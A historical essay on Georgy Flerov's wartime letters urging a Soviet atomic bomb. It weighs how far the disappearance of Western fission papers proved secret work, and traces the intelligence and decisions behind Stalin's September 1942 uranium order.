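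Nobody seems to have recorded which journal volumes the library held, but the dates of the last American papers narrow it down. The *Physical Review* printed McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium in June 1940 and the Leningrad note, which reported Flerov's own work, in July. If the library's foreign journals had ended that summer, Flerov would have seen an active field. To see a gap, he needed issues from the autumn of 1940 and preferably most of 1941. Dyakov and Gurevich also put the disappearance of open uranium papers in the middle of 1940. A university town had quite possibly received the later issues, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both at peace until June 1941.

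In May 1942 the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, asked the Academy of Sciences whether nuclear energy had any practical use. Khlopin wrote the reply and, like Flerov, remarked that foreign publications on the subject had almost ceased over the past year. He thought this was the only reason to believe that people abroad considered the work important and were doing it in secret. Khlopin may have worked this out for himself or heard it from Flerov, whose campaign was several months old by then. Either way, his reply is the firmer evidence that a Soviet reader could see the gap, because it is an official letter from that spring, held in the Academy's archive.

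No such document supports the library scene. Holloway began his research before the Soviet archives opened and relied heavily on interviews, as he explained in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). When he met Flerov, Flerov was in his seventies and looking back almost half a century. Holloway thought that the documents released since his book came out would change some things in it but not the fundamental story. That is probably true of the library visit too. Flerov's letters show that he knew about the missing papers, so he must have looked at foreign journals, even if exactly where he did so is uncertain.

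### The letters

Flerov wrote to at least four people between the winter of 1941–42 and the summer of 1942.

| Addressee | Date | Did the letter arrive? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Kurchatov | Winter of 1941–42 | Yes | The calculations and a sketch of a bomb |
| Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for Stalin's war cabinet | Uncertain, by summer 1942 | Yes | Quoted lines, and Kaftanov's own recollection |
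| Joseph Stalin | April 1942 | Unknown | Quoted lines and a copy; the fate of the original is unclear |
| Stalin's secretary | Spring or summer 1942 | Unknown | The fate of the original is unclear |

Kurchatov had been away from Kazan when Flerov spoke there, so Flerov set out the case for him in writing. He argued, with pages of calculations, that a chain reaction with fast neutrons was achievable. Most Soviet work had dealt with slow neutrons, which suit a reactor. A bomb needs fast neutrons because the uranium would blow itself apart, stopping the reaction, before the neutrons had time to slow down.

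He also drew an experimental bomb of what is now called the gun type, which keeps the material in pieces too small to sustain a chain reaction and then shoots them together. Dyakov and Gurevich describe the drawing as, in effect, the first outline of an atomic bomb's construction, and say that Kurchatov later included it in one of his first reports to the government. This shows that Kurchatov kept the letter, although he did not answer it at the time.

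Flerov's colleagues had been working on the same question just before the war. In a paper written in 1941, Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Holloway says they started from a paper on critical mass that Peierls, after wondering whether to publish it, had published openly in a Cambridge journal. The German invasion stopped their paper from appearing, and it came out in 1983. Flerov might have known the result from talking to them, but a good physicist in Leningrad could in any case have worked out that a bomb needed kilograms rather than tons.

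Kurchatov had left nuclear physics and was then protecting warships against magnetic mines. Flerov told a friend in a letter that he hoped what he had written would help bring back the "prodigal son". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he turned to Stalin because Kurchatov did not reply. The Academy's historians attribute his letter to Stalin to the cool reception in Kazan, and he may well have had both reasons.

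Sergei Kaftanov had run Soviet higher education before the war. He was now the scientific representative of the State Defence Committee (GKO), the small body under Stalin that ran the war effort. He had visited Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin while Germany and the Soviet Union were briefly on friendly terms, so Flerov could write to him without explaining what fission was.

The historian German Goncharov has published some lines from this letter. In them Flerov granted that history was being made on the battlefields, but reminded Kaftanov that science was arming itself in the research laboratories. He wrote that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. He added that the only way to make up for "half a year of idleness" was to resume the work on a larger scale than before the war.

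That phrase suggests a date around the end of December 1941, half a year after Soviet fission work stopped in June. But the Academy's historians place Flerov's appeal to Kaftanov in the spring and summer of 1942. He may have written more than once, or reused a text he had drafted months earlier. If the quoted lines do date from December, they are further evidence that he was pressing for a bomb before he could use the papers' disappearance as an argument.

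It is also not quite certain that the letter Kaftanov read was addressed to him. Dyakov and Gurevich write that one of Flerov's letters to the country's highest authorities ended up with him. Flerov may have written to Kaftanov directly, or to someone more senior whose staff passed the letter to Kaftanov as the official responsible for science. An office would normally do that with a letter about neutrons from an unknown lieutenant. In a memoir published in 1985, Kaftanov remembered Flerov's letter as one of the reasons he raised the matter with Ioffe.

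Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to Peierls, who follows Holloway. In the letter he proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb, the results would be so huge that "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

The Academy's historians record that Flerov wrote to Stalin's secretary, but they don't describe what the letter said. Writing to the secretary was a sensible precaution for someone who wanted Stalin to see a particular letter.

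### The case he put to Stalin

Flerov had to persuade Stalin that a bomb was possible and that somebody else was already building one. He could argue the first point from physics, as he had done to the seminar and to Kurchatov, but he had no way to see what other countries were doing. Soviet agents in Britain had sent Moscow a secret report on the bomb in the autumn of 1941, but nobody would have shown it to a junior air force officer.

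According to the Academy's historians, Flerov's appeals of 1942 pointed to the sudden end of nuclear publications in the foreign scientific press as a sign that secret work on nuclear weapons had begun in the West. Whether or not the missing papers justified that conclusion, they gave him an answer to the strongest objection he had met in Kazan, where Ioffe and the others could say that a bomb was too distant to matter in this war. If the Americans, with more money and more physicists, had thought the work worth hiding, it was harder to keep calling it a project for the distant future.

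The senior physicists had been avoiding that question. In Kazan they could listen politely and do nothing, but at the proposed meeting, called by the government, they would have had to say on the record whether a bomb was possible and whether the country should try to make one.

The warning about guilt was also aimed at Flerov's own seniors, who had let the work lapse. He named no one in the sentence quoted above, but after the Kazan seminar Ioffe was the obvious candidate. The warning was dangerous because a reader in the Kremlin could have taken the letter as a denunciation, and Stalin's government had shot or imprisoned a great many people for less than abandoning a decisive weapon. Flerov may have meant it as a denunciation, or he may just have been furious after months of getting nowhere.

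### What survives, and what the popular story gets wrong

Russian editors had published several volumes of documents from the atomic project by 2013, but Dyakov and Gurevich wrote that year that the fate of the originals of Flerov's letters to the government was still unclear. Historians know what he was proposing mainly from his letters and reports to Kurchatov and Ioffe. The lines quoted from the letter to Stalin presumably come from a draft or a copy. A copy is on Flerov's desk at Dubna, the town north of Moscow where he later ran a laboratory. His colleagues have kept the office as it was when he died in 1990.

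The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. Although a copy proves what Flerov wrote, it doesn't prove that anyone in the Kremlin opened the letter. Of the people Flerov wrote to, only Kaftanov and Kurchatov confirmed that his letters had reached them. The letter to Stalin became the famous one, but the letter to Kaftanov is much more likely to have been read by someone with influence.

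The detail about the desk comes from Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), a retelling by the historian William Ashworth. It also repeats several common mistakes. For example, Ashworth writes that Flerov searched journals "such as Physical Review Letters", which did not exist until 1958. Flerov needed the *Physical Review*, where his own note had appeared.

Ashworth also writes that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. In April 1942 the gap was a few months short of two years, because McMillan and Abelson's letter and the Leningrad note both came out after April 1940. Publication had not stopped entirely either. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, and Khlopin, writing that same spring, said only that publication had "almost" stopped.

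The order to resume uranium research, signed by Stalin, is dated 28 September 1942, five months after the letter. It gave the Academy until the following April to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible at all. Ashworth's statement that Stalin "promptly" set up a bomb programme therefore overstates the speed of the response, even if the letter had something to do with the order.

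Flerov returned to physics in August 1942, but his return is often dated to 1943. The second Scientific Russia item says the army recalled him from the front that year, after intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb, and the American museum also gives 1943. According to the administrative record in Dyakov and Gurevich, a government commission on exemptions from military service decided on 5 June 1942 to recall Flerov and some other physicists, but deferred his service only until the end of the year. Ioffe pressed for a full discharge, and Flerov was back on the institute's staff from 20 August. The wrong date probably comes from his later move to Kurchatov's new nuclear laboratory. Ioffe signed the order that set up the laboratory in August 1943, and Flerov was one of the eleven scientists it listed.

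## How much the missing papers proved

By April 1942, when Flerov wrote to Stalin, the United States had decided to turn its uranium research into a large programme. Flerov was therefore right about the secret work, but the missing papers may have been weak evidence for it. Fission papers could have disappeared for reasons unrelated to a bomb, and the strength of his case depends on how well a reader in 1942 could rule those reasons out.

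### Other reasons for papers to disappear

Each explanation implies something about the rest of the journals, which a reader could check.

| Explanation | What else the reader should find |
|---|---|
| A secret bomb project | Fission papers stop, and many of their authors stop publishing altogether |
| Precaution, in case a bomb turns out to be possible | Fission papers stop, but their authors go on writing about other subjects |
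| General wartime censorship | Papers stop in every field with military uses |
| Physicists busy with radar and other war work | All of physics gets thinner, and familiar names vanish |
| Journals not arriving | Whole issues are missing from the shelf |
| A field that had run dry | Fission papers tail off slowly, and their authors move to new subjects |

Missing journals are the easiest to check, because issues carry numbers. Deliveries also held up better than one might expect in a war. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, write that German physicists had McMillan and Abelson's June 1940 letter on neptunium by July or August. (They call it the last paper on nuclear power to appear during the war, which overlooks Flerov and Petrzhak's own note in July.)

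Flerov also had good reason to reject the idea that fission research had run out of questions. He had just helped discover a new kind of fission, and nobody had yet published a report of a working chain reaction. The number of papers doesn't normally fall to almost nothing in a field with so many open questions.

General censorship, which the Americans had announced, was a better explanation. TIME reported that the censorship was meant to keep even data of "indirect military significance" from the enemy. But American fission papers had largely stopped by the summer of 1940, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war. A reader who knew this would have wondered why a neutral country was holding back this subject so early.

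By 1942 the strongest alternative explanation for the missing papers was that physicists had moved to other war work. According to Smyth, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total, while the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million. These budgets indicate that an American physicist who had stopped publishing by then was much more likely to be working on radar than on uranium. Even if the fission authors had stopped publishing altogether, as one of the Russian accounts says, their silence would fit radar work about as well as work on a bomb.

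In 1940, papers were being withheld as a precaution, which is the explanation hardest to distinguish from a bomb project. When Breit's committee began reviewing papers that June, the Army and Navy had provided $6,000 for uranium research. The first contract under the new defence research committee, for $40,000, took effect in November. Before that, researchers had spent only very small sums, including about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium. The British were more optimistic and had an official report by July 1941, but the Americans did not decide to enlarge their programme until that December.

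American physicists stopped publishing on fission well before their government had a bomb programme. They stopped because they thought a bomb might be possible, and some of them were doing small secret experiments to find out. The missing papers were good evidence of this, but Flerov claimed that work on a weapon had begun. The absence of papers in 1940 and 1941 could not justify that claim, which became true of the United States only a few months before he wrote to Stalin.

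### Putting numbers on the silence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless as evidence, and a large ratio means it is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

To use the ratio, the reader first turns a starting belief into odds. A 20 percent chance of a secret bomb project is 0.2 against 0.8, or odds of 0.25. The calculation is then:

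new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The figures that follow are illustrative. Nobody in 1942 wrote such numbers down, and a historian could defend quite different ones.

Suppose that physics papers of all kinds, including those on fission, have become scarcer. If there is a project, the reader would expect this with a probability of 0.9. If there isn't, the war could still cause it in the ways just described, with a probability of, say, 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds of a project rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43 percent. A project is now a serious possibility, but still less likely than not.

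If fission papers stopped while papers on related physics continued, then censorship of everything military, a general move to radar, or a lost shipment of journals would not explain the pattern. The probability of the silence without a project might be only 0.05. The likelihood ratio would then be 18, the odds of a project would rise to 4.5 to 1, and the probability of a project would be 82 percent.

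The prior and the 0.9 are the same in both cases. The probability rises from 43 to 82 percent only because a selective silence is harder to explain in some other way.

The 0.05 is probably too low, however, because it leaves little room for precaution. Physicists who are merely worried about a bomb will also withhold fission papers and go on publishing the rest. Raising the figure to 0.2 to allow for this brings the ratio down to 4.5 and the result to 53 percent. A reader's starting belief makes a large difference too:

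| Starting belief in a project | All physics thins out (ratio 3) | Fission alone stops, allowing for precaution (ratio 4.5) | Fission alone stops (ratio 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 19 percent | 49 percent |
| 20 percent | 43 percent | 53 percent | 82 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 82 percent | 95 percent |

Most of the senior Soviet physicists thought a bomb was far off, so they would start near the top of the table. Flerov, who had already sketched a bomb, would start near the bottom. He and they could have agreed about every paper and still disagreed about whether the Allies had a secret project.

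In Golovin's story, Flerov also noticed that no American had replied to his discovery. If he did, the missing reply added very little to the evidence from the missing papers, because Breit's committee and the move to war work would account for both.

When the Paris telegram said in 1939 only that Joliot's experiments were secret, Szilard correctly guessed that they were about fission. According to Weart, Szilard took the secrecy to be the ordinary kind, in which a scientist keeps a result quiet until it is ready so that rivals can't use the hint to get ahead. Scientists do that with all kinds of results, so the word "secret" was weak evidence that the subject was fission. His guess rested almost entirely on what he already believed.

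But the news of fission had just broken, and within days Fermi wrote to Joliot that he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was studying it. If Szilard already thought it 80 percent likely that Joliot was studying it too, a telegram with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would have raised that to 86 percent, so he would have been nearly as sure without it.

### Which issues Flerov needed

Whether one of the higher ratios applies to Flerov depends on which issues he read. For the first year after June 1940, the contrast between fission and other physics was probably quite sharp. Judging by figures TIME published a year later, most American physicists had not yet moved to military problems in the spring of 1941 and were still free to publish.

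By the spring of 1942, most papers on neighbouring topics in nuclear physics had disappeared from the journals too. Physics Today quotes a postwar text that dates the end of free research in the whole field of nuclear physics to 1941. A reader who had only the newest issues would have seen fission papers disappear along with the others, which is much weaker evidence of secret work on fission than if fission papers alone had disappeared.

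The absence of fission papers was most noticeable when the secret work was smallest, so it was a poor guide to the scale of that work. In the winter of 1940–41, a reader could have seen that fission was missing from otherwise normal journals, but the Americans were then spending only tens of thousands of dollars on measurements. A year later they had decided on a large programme, but so little physics was being published openly that the gap was less conspicuous.

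### Khlopin's answer to the GRU

Khlopin noticed the same lack of fission papers as Flerov but gave the opposite advice. In his reply to the GRU, he treated the missing papers as the only sign that people abroad valued the work enough to do it secretly. This claim was more modest than Flerov's, and the evidence supported it better.

He then explained why the Academy's own institutes had suspended their research. The Academy's historians quote him as saying that the institutes had left their main equipment, including his institute's cyclotron, in Leningrad when they moved east. He and his colleagues also thought it "very unlikely" that anyone could put nuclear energy to military use during the war.

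The missing papers were evidence that foreigners were working in secret, but they had little bearing on whether that work would produce a bomb during the war. Many secret projects fail or finish too late. The chance of a wartime bomb was the chance that a project existed multiplied by the chance that it would succeed in time if it did. Suppose that Khlopin and Flerov both put the chance that a project existed at 80 percent, but Khlopin gave such a project a 5 percent chance of finishing before the war ended and Flerov gave it 50 percent. Khlopin would then put the overall chance at 4 percent and Flerov at 40 percent.

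Khlopin had been sceptical for some time. According to the same historians, when he reviewed Maslov and Shpinel's application for a patent on a uranium bomb, he objected less to their design than to the whole idea of a nuclear explosion. He was also a radiochemist who had spent his career extracting tiny amounts of radioactive material from ore, and may have understood better than Flerov what it would take to separate kilograms of uranium-235.

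The two men were also considering different periods. Khlopin reasonably limited his answer to the current war, since army intelligence had asked him about practical use and the German army was deep inside the country. Flerov had told Kaftanov that the first state with a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. That would be equally true if the bomb came after the war, so the Soviet Union could still be in serious trouble later even if Khlopin was right about the timing.

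Even a 4 percent chance might have justified putting a few dozen physicists back to work, since assigning them was a small sacrifice compared with facing a nuclear-armed rival without a bomb. Khlopin does not seem to have weighed it that way. As the head of an evacuated institute, he may have worried more about promising the army something he could not deliver. A lieutenant outside the institutes would not have had to keep such a promise.

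Khlopin asked the GRU to send any information it had on the subject to the Academy's special department. This was sensible, because the GRU had sources other than journals, and one good document from inside a foreign project would be far more useful than another month of looking for missing papers.

### British physicists reading German journals

British physicists knew about their own secret project and wanted to know whether Germany had one. Rudolf Peierls looked into this himself after a discouraging exchange with British intelligence. In *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, a clip from the American Institute of Physics' oral history collection, he recalls suggesting that the officers trace the movements of German physicists, beginning with Werner Heisenberg. They replied that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that there was no record of his ever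 having left Britain.

Peierls decided to work from publications. Each semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift* printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the list would be very hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if it named a lecturer who wasn't there. It showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, though atomic energy work was only part of the reason.

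There were exceptions, such as Heisenberg, who was not lecturing. A paper from Leipzig, evidently a student's thesis, acknowledged help from Heisenberg's colleague Friedrich Hund but not from Heisenberg, though the subject would have interested him. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was either away or too busy, and probably "up to something". He also noted who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal, and drew up a list of people likely to be involved. Overall he judged that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

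The clip probably comes from *Oral history interview with Rudolf Ernst Peierls* (1985), in which case Peierls was recalling work from about forty years earlier. But reports from the time suggest the same thing. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes two. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee physicist who worked with Peierls, wrote the first, probably in late 1941. It discusses a paper by the German physicist Fritz Houtermans on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Fuchs found no attempt to apply the calculations to a large plant and thought they had little practical value. He warned that the paper might be a "blind", published to mislead, but did not seem to take that possibility very seriously.

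Fuchs and Peierls wrote the second report together in August 1942, after going through about six months of German literature. They found some papers relevant to their own project, but most dealt with minor matters, and they were not especially alarmed.

Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German uranium project involved fewer than a hundred people and cost about 10 million marks over the entire war, roughly a thousandth of the American effort. Historians still argue over how hard the German physicists tried to make a bomb. Popp and his co-authors dispute Mark Walker's interpretation in other respects, but they agree with him that the German state never started a large-scale programme.

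Peierls had better evidence than Flerov because he looked at where physicists were as well as what they were publishing. A few people can keep a subject out of the journals, but a crash programme needs a large share of a country's physicists, and their students will notice when they leave. If, again only for illustration, a crash programme would leave the lecture lists looking normal one time in twenty and a small project would do so four times in five, normal lists would reduce an even chance of a crash programme to about 6 percent.

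This method was much less useful for finding out what a particular physicist knew. In August 1941, three months before the paper that Fuchs dismissed, Houtermans wrote an unpublished report outlining a reactor for producing plutonium. He was not a member of the main German uranium project, and his idea led to nothing there. Still, anyone who judged him by his published work would have badly underestimated what he knew.

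### The German silence was incomplete

German fission papers did become scarce. The government stopped open publication in the autumn of 1939, according to Popp and de Klerk, and physicists on the uranium project typed up their results as secret reports in ten copies. But the reports were written like ordinary scientific papers, and the authorities let several appear in journals after a delay. In 1942 they cleared a paper by Kurt Starke on detecting neptunium, and later allowed Hahn and Strassmann to publish on separating it.

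German journals kept publishing related physics throughout the war. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation, many by prominent people in the uranium project, including Heisenberg, Hahn and Harteck. A reader applying Flerov's reasoning would have seen fission papers become rare while papers on related subjects kept appearing, and might have inferred a German bomb project. Germany did have secret uranium research, but most of it was basic physics and small reactor experiments, and none dealt with how a bomb works. The German case therefore supports Khlopin's cautious version of the inference and counts against Flerov's.

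Soviet scientists read the German evidence more accurately. Heisenberg had found time to publish a book of fifteen lectures on cosmic rays from a symposium in 1942, and Popp and colleagues report that Soviet scientists took this as a sign that Germany was not working on an atomic bomb. But Heisenberg was the leading scientist on the German reactor work, so they would have been wrong to conclude that he had nothing to do with uranium.

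A published paper could also arouse suspicion. On 4 March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the American bomb laboratory, wrote to a Manhattan Project security officer about a paper by two German physicists, Maurer and Pose. The paper, which began as a secret report in January 1942, concerned the half-life of uranium-238. It was probably the same work that Petrzhak and Flerov later listed as the first confirmation of their own discovery. At face value it meant that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that their apparent ignorance could be deliberate or feigned.

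He was right to consider that the normal papers might be a trick, because a government that knows its enemies read the journals can print harmless papers to reassure them. But he could not dismiss every normal paper for that reason. If normal papers count as a trick and missing papers count as secrecy, the journals can never be evidence against a project.

### What the Germans made of the American silence

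It would be useful to know whether German physicists also noticed the American gap, since they had read the same papers in 1939 and had more reason than the Soviet physicists to fear an American bomb. Popp and colleagues write that the Germans "may well have suspected" their former colleagues of working on something secret, but cite no document for this. The guess is reasonable, because the last important American letter had reached Berlin in the summer of 1940, and physicists waiting for a follow-up would have noticed that none came.

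If the Germans did notice, they may have drawn a milder conclusion than Flerov. Their own fission papers had stopped appearing in print in 1939, and they knew how little work was going on in secret. They could naturally have assumed that an American project was of similar size. Popp and colleagues add that German intelligence apparently didn't know about the huge numbers of people the Americans later hired, and had no wish to find out.

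The British were holding ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall in England when the news of Hiroshima came, and secretly recorded their conversations. Popp and colleagues find the scientists' ignorance of nuclear weapons in those conversations "almost unbelievable". Whatever the scientists had concluded from the missing American papers, it had not led them to work out how a bomb would function, as Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days in 1940.

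### Method, progress and date

Flerov could not have learned from the missing papers how to make a bomb, or even that the secret work was meant to produce one. Work on a reactor would have been reason enough for secrecy. The German navy was interested in reactors for driving ships, and the first large American contract paid for experiments with uranium and carbon, which were steps towards a reactor. Flerov expected a bomb because he had worked out for himself that one was possible.

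A single published letter helped German physicists more than the absence of other papers did. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who worked closely with Heisenberg, reasoned that the neptunium made in a reactor could serve as an explosive. McMillan and Abelson's letter pointed him to plutonium instead. The papers that Szilard and others held back would have been at least as useful, but German physicists could not infer their contents from their absence.

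Readers also could not judge the project's progress from the missing papers, because once publication had nearly stopped, the project's growth made no further difference to the journals. They would have found almost no American fission papers in late 1940, when Columbia's contract was for $40,000, or in mid-1944, when the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people.

Flerov and Khlopin could not have worked out a date from the journals either. Khlopin's forecast was right about the war with Germany, which ended in May 1945, two months before the first American test, but wrong about the war with Japan, where the United States dropped two bombs that August.

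## What moved the Soviet government to start a bomb project

When Stalin signed the order to resume uranium research on 28 September 1942, officials in Moscow had been hearing about uranium bombs for almost two years. Besides Flerov's letters, they had received a prewar bomb proposal from physicists in Kharkov, a spy's copy of a secret British report, and a notebook taken from a German officer and handed in by an army engineer. They ignored or rejected most of this when it first arrived, so the letters' influence depends on who read them and what else those people knew.

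### The proposals from Kharkov

Khlopin had helped to reject Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel's application for a patent on a uranium bomb. With a colleague, F. F. Lange, they had also applied to patent a centrifuge for separating uranium-235. Separating the isotope was probably harder than designing the bomb.

In February 1941 Maslov appealed directly to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko. He wrote that a cubic metre of uranium oxide could release as much energy as the great dam on the Dnieper produced in 25 years (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). He added that uranium could give aircraft an almost endless range and would very likely make an explosive of unheard-of power. He asked for a uranium laboratory where physicists could work beside engineers, chemists and military specialists.

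The government made no decision. Maslov had told Timoshenko that his case rested on published research, most of it foreign. He did not mention that American fission papers had been disappearing since the previous summer, although this might have helped him. Either he had not noticed or he did not think it meant anything.

Shpinel was still disputing the rejection of the bomb design sixty years later. The design used neutron-absorbing walls to keep several portions of uranium apart until an ordinary explosive blew the walls away. In *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*, Goncharov and Ryabev (2001) called the application "obviously irrelevant", though interesting as the first Soviet claim to have invented a bomb design. After Shpinel objected, they added that no material could make such walls both compact and completely neutron-proof. In *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and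 L D Ryabev*, Shpinel (2002) replied that the walls did not have to stop every neutron, and that only experiments could have settled the matter. He also thought that if the government had accepted the proposals, work could have begun two years before Stalin's order.

That seems optimistic. Even a quick acceptance would have given the Kharkov group only a few months before the German invasion, which stopped much better established research in Leningrad. The order of September 1942 did assign Lange to work on the centrifuge. In December 1946, after Hiroshima had shown that nuclear explosions were possible, the defence ministry granted the inventors their certificates, four years after Maslov had died of wounds in a Baku hospital.

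### The British report and Beria's suspicions

Soviet espionage produced much better evidence than the journals did. According to Sergei Builo's *The Secret of the "Atomic Notebook"* (2018), the first reliable reports of British work on a bomb reached the GRU and the NKVD in August and September 1941. The NKVD, the security police under Lavrentiy Beria, ran its own foreign intelligence service.

By October the NKVD had the text of the MAUD report, the secret British study that had found a uranium bomb feasible that July. John Cairncross, one of the British spies known as the Cambridge Five, had passed it to an NKVD officer at the Soviet embassy in London. The six physicists on the MAUD committee had concluded that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, and that Britain could have the material in about two or three years. Anyone in Moscow who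 trusted the report knew that the secret work was aimed at a weapon, which Flerov could only infer six months later.

Nobody acted on the material from the Cambridge spies. David Holloway gives two reasons in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The German army was driving towards Moscow, so a bomb that might exist in three years was not an urgent concern. Beria also suspected a trap, because the material seemed too good to be true.

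Flerov's observation that fission papers had disappeared could have helped address the suspicion that the report was a hoax. American journals had begun withholding the papers more than a year before the report reached Moscow, and a hoax aimed at the Soviet Union in 1941 would not explain that. There is no sign that anyone compared the report with the journals. Kurchatov first saw the report in October or November 1942, and until then the physicists who knew the journals had probably never heard of it.

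Beria's delay makes it difficult to credit the NKVD with prompting the order. His officers drafted a note for Stalin in March 1942, but Builo writes that Beria sent it only on 6 October, eight days after Stalin had signed the order. If that date is right, the note came too late to cause the order. Kovalchuk and colleagues also describe such a note from Beria, but date it only to autumn 1942. They write that the leadership listened to scientists whom intelligence supported. That may still be true, since Beria sat on the GKO with Stalin and could have told him about the British work in conversation.

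Good information about the American programme seems to have come later still. Boris Merkulov, the People's Commissar for State Security, wrote to Beria in October 1944 that important data on the start of American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943 (Merkulov 1944).

### A German officer's notebook

The notebook is the most poorly documented item that reached Moscow. Colonel Ilya Starinov, an expert in mines and sabotage, described it in a postscript to a New Year greeting for 1975 to Builo's father. On the night of 23 February 1942, Soviet troops raided a German garrison at Krivaya Kosa, on the Sea of Azov. A sergeant-major named Repin brought back a thick notebook full of formulae, graphs and diagrams. Starinov showed it to university teachers in Rostov who read German, then took it to Sergei Kaftanov's office at the GKO on his front commander's advice. Kaftanov's assistant, the chemist Stepan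 Balezin, decided that the author was discussing real possibilities for using atomic energy in war.

In his 1985 memoir, Kaftanov instead wrote that Ukrainian partisans had killed a German officer and given his notebook to Starinov, who delivered it in April 1942. Flerov repeated the partisan version late in life. Other writers say the raiders found the notebook in an abandoned Opel, or credit a naval officer who later became a war hero.

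The raid is well attested, because an NKVD officer wrote a report on it four days later, but he did not mention a notebook. Builo suggests that Starinov had kept it from the NKVD and sent it straight to the GKO. That's possible, but the report may also leave out the notebook because it came from somewhere else.

The notebook's exact contents are still unknown, although Builo reproduces what he identifies as a fragment. A historian of military intelligence names the owner as Hans Vandervelde, a German nuclear physicist, but cannot explain why he was on the Sea of Azov. Press accounts have credited him with energy calculations for a uranium bomb and drawings of a reactor and the bomb itself. The calculations are conceivable, since Kovalchuk and colleagues write that German scientists calculated a critical mass in early 1940. Drawings of a bomb would be more surprising from a member of the German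 uranium project, which worked mainly towards a reactor. The notebook's writer may equally have been an engineer who had read the journals of 1939 and was working out the ideas on his own.

Kaftanov and Balezin could not have known which it was, and the notebook may have worried them more than a better source would have. Flerov was warning mainly about the Americans and the British, who were now allies, but the notebook suggested that the Germans, whose army was deep inside the Soviet Union, were also thinking about a bomb. Holloway says that news of some German work reached Stalin by a different route from the British material, which may be a reference to the notebook.

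### How Kaftanov and Ioffe came to write to the GKO

In August 1942 the GRU sent information of the kind Khlopin had asked for, but according to the Academy's historians it went to Kaftanov at the GKO, not to the Academy. By the end of that month Kaftanov had the GRU's material, the German notebook and a letter from Flerov. If Flerov used the argument from the missing papers in that letter, Kaftanov is the first official known to have had both that argument and intelligence about foreign work. The published lines from the letter do not mention journals.

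Flerov was also back in Kazan by then. His recall from the army is weak evidence that anyone had acted on his letters, because the same decision released other physicists. Ioffe's push for his full discharge is more interesting, because Ioffe had been cool towards Flerov's talk. Ioffe may have been coming round to the idea of a bomb, or may just have wanted a good experimenter back.

Kaftanov then went to Ioffe, and they signed a short letter asking the GKO to set up a scientific centre for atomic weapons. Kaftanov's memoir is the main evidence for why he did this. In summarizing it, the Academy's historians and Builo both cite Flerov's letter, but the Academy's historians add the material from the GRU, while Builo adds the notebook. Kaftanov may have mentioned all three, or the Academy's historians may have counted the notebook as GRU material.

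Kaftanov wrote more than forty years after these events, when the official Soviet account already gave Flerov's letter a leading role. Both could have affected his memory. He had less reason to invent the notebook, because it did nothing for the reputation of Soviet physics.

Kaftanov recalled that several important agencies, including the state planning commission, opposed the proposal when it came before the GKO. By his account, Stalin walked up and down the room for a while and then said that it had to be done. Kaftanov may have embellished the scene over the years, but the planners' opposition is easy to believe, since the Germans were fighting their way into Stalingrad in September 1942.

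### The orders of September 1942 and February 1943

In 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy to resume studying whether the energy of uranium fission could be used, and to report by 1 April 1943 on "the possibility of creating a uranium bomb or uranium fuel" (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, Wilson Center Digital Archive; "Ukrainian" is a mistake, as the committee was Stalin's). The order was for a feasibility study and did not commit him to building anything.

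For this purpose the Academy was to set up a special laboratory of the atomic nucleus in Kazan. Ioffe's institute, Khlopin's institute and the Ukrainian Academy, where Lange worked, were to try separating uranium isotopes, either in centrifuges or by thermal diffusion. Thermal diffusion relies on the tendency of light and heavy molecules to drift apart between a hot surface and a cold one.

Holloway says Ioffe drafted the order, which would explain why it is so specific. Only five people received the full text: Kaftanov, Ioffe, Molotov (Stalin's deputy on the GKO), the president of the Academy, and the head of the government's administrative office. Beria was not on the list. He could easily have found out about the order, but his absence is another sign that the proposal came through Kaftanov and not the NKVD.

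Khlopin was not on the list either, although he chaired the Uranium Commission. When he finally saw the order, he sent Ioffe and Kaftanov a long research plan, much of which his own institute could have carried out. The Academy's historians think he was somewhat bewildered, or even annoyed, that nobody had consulted him.

Finding a leader took several months. Ioffe, who was 63, declined because of his age. Kapitsa told Molotov that the bomb was a matter for the future, not a weapon for this war. Molotov later recalled that this left him with Kurchatov, the youngest candidate and still little known, who made a good impression on him when they met.

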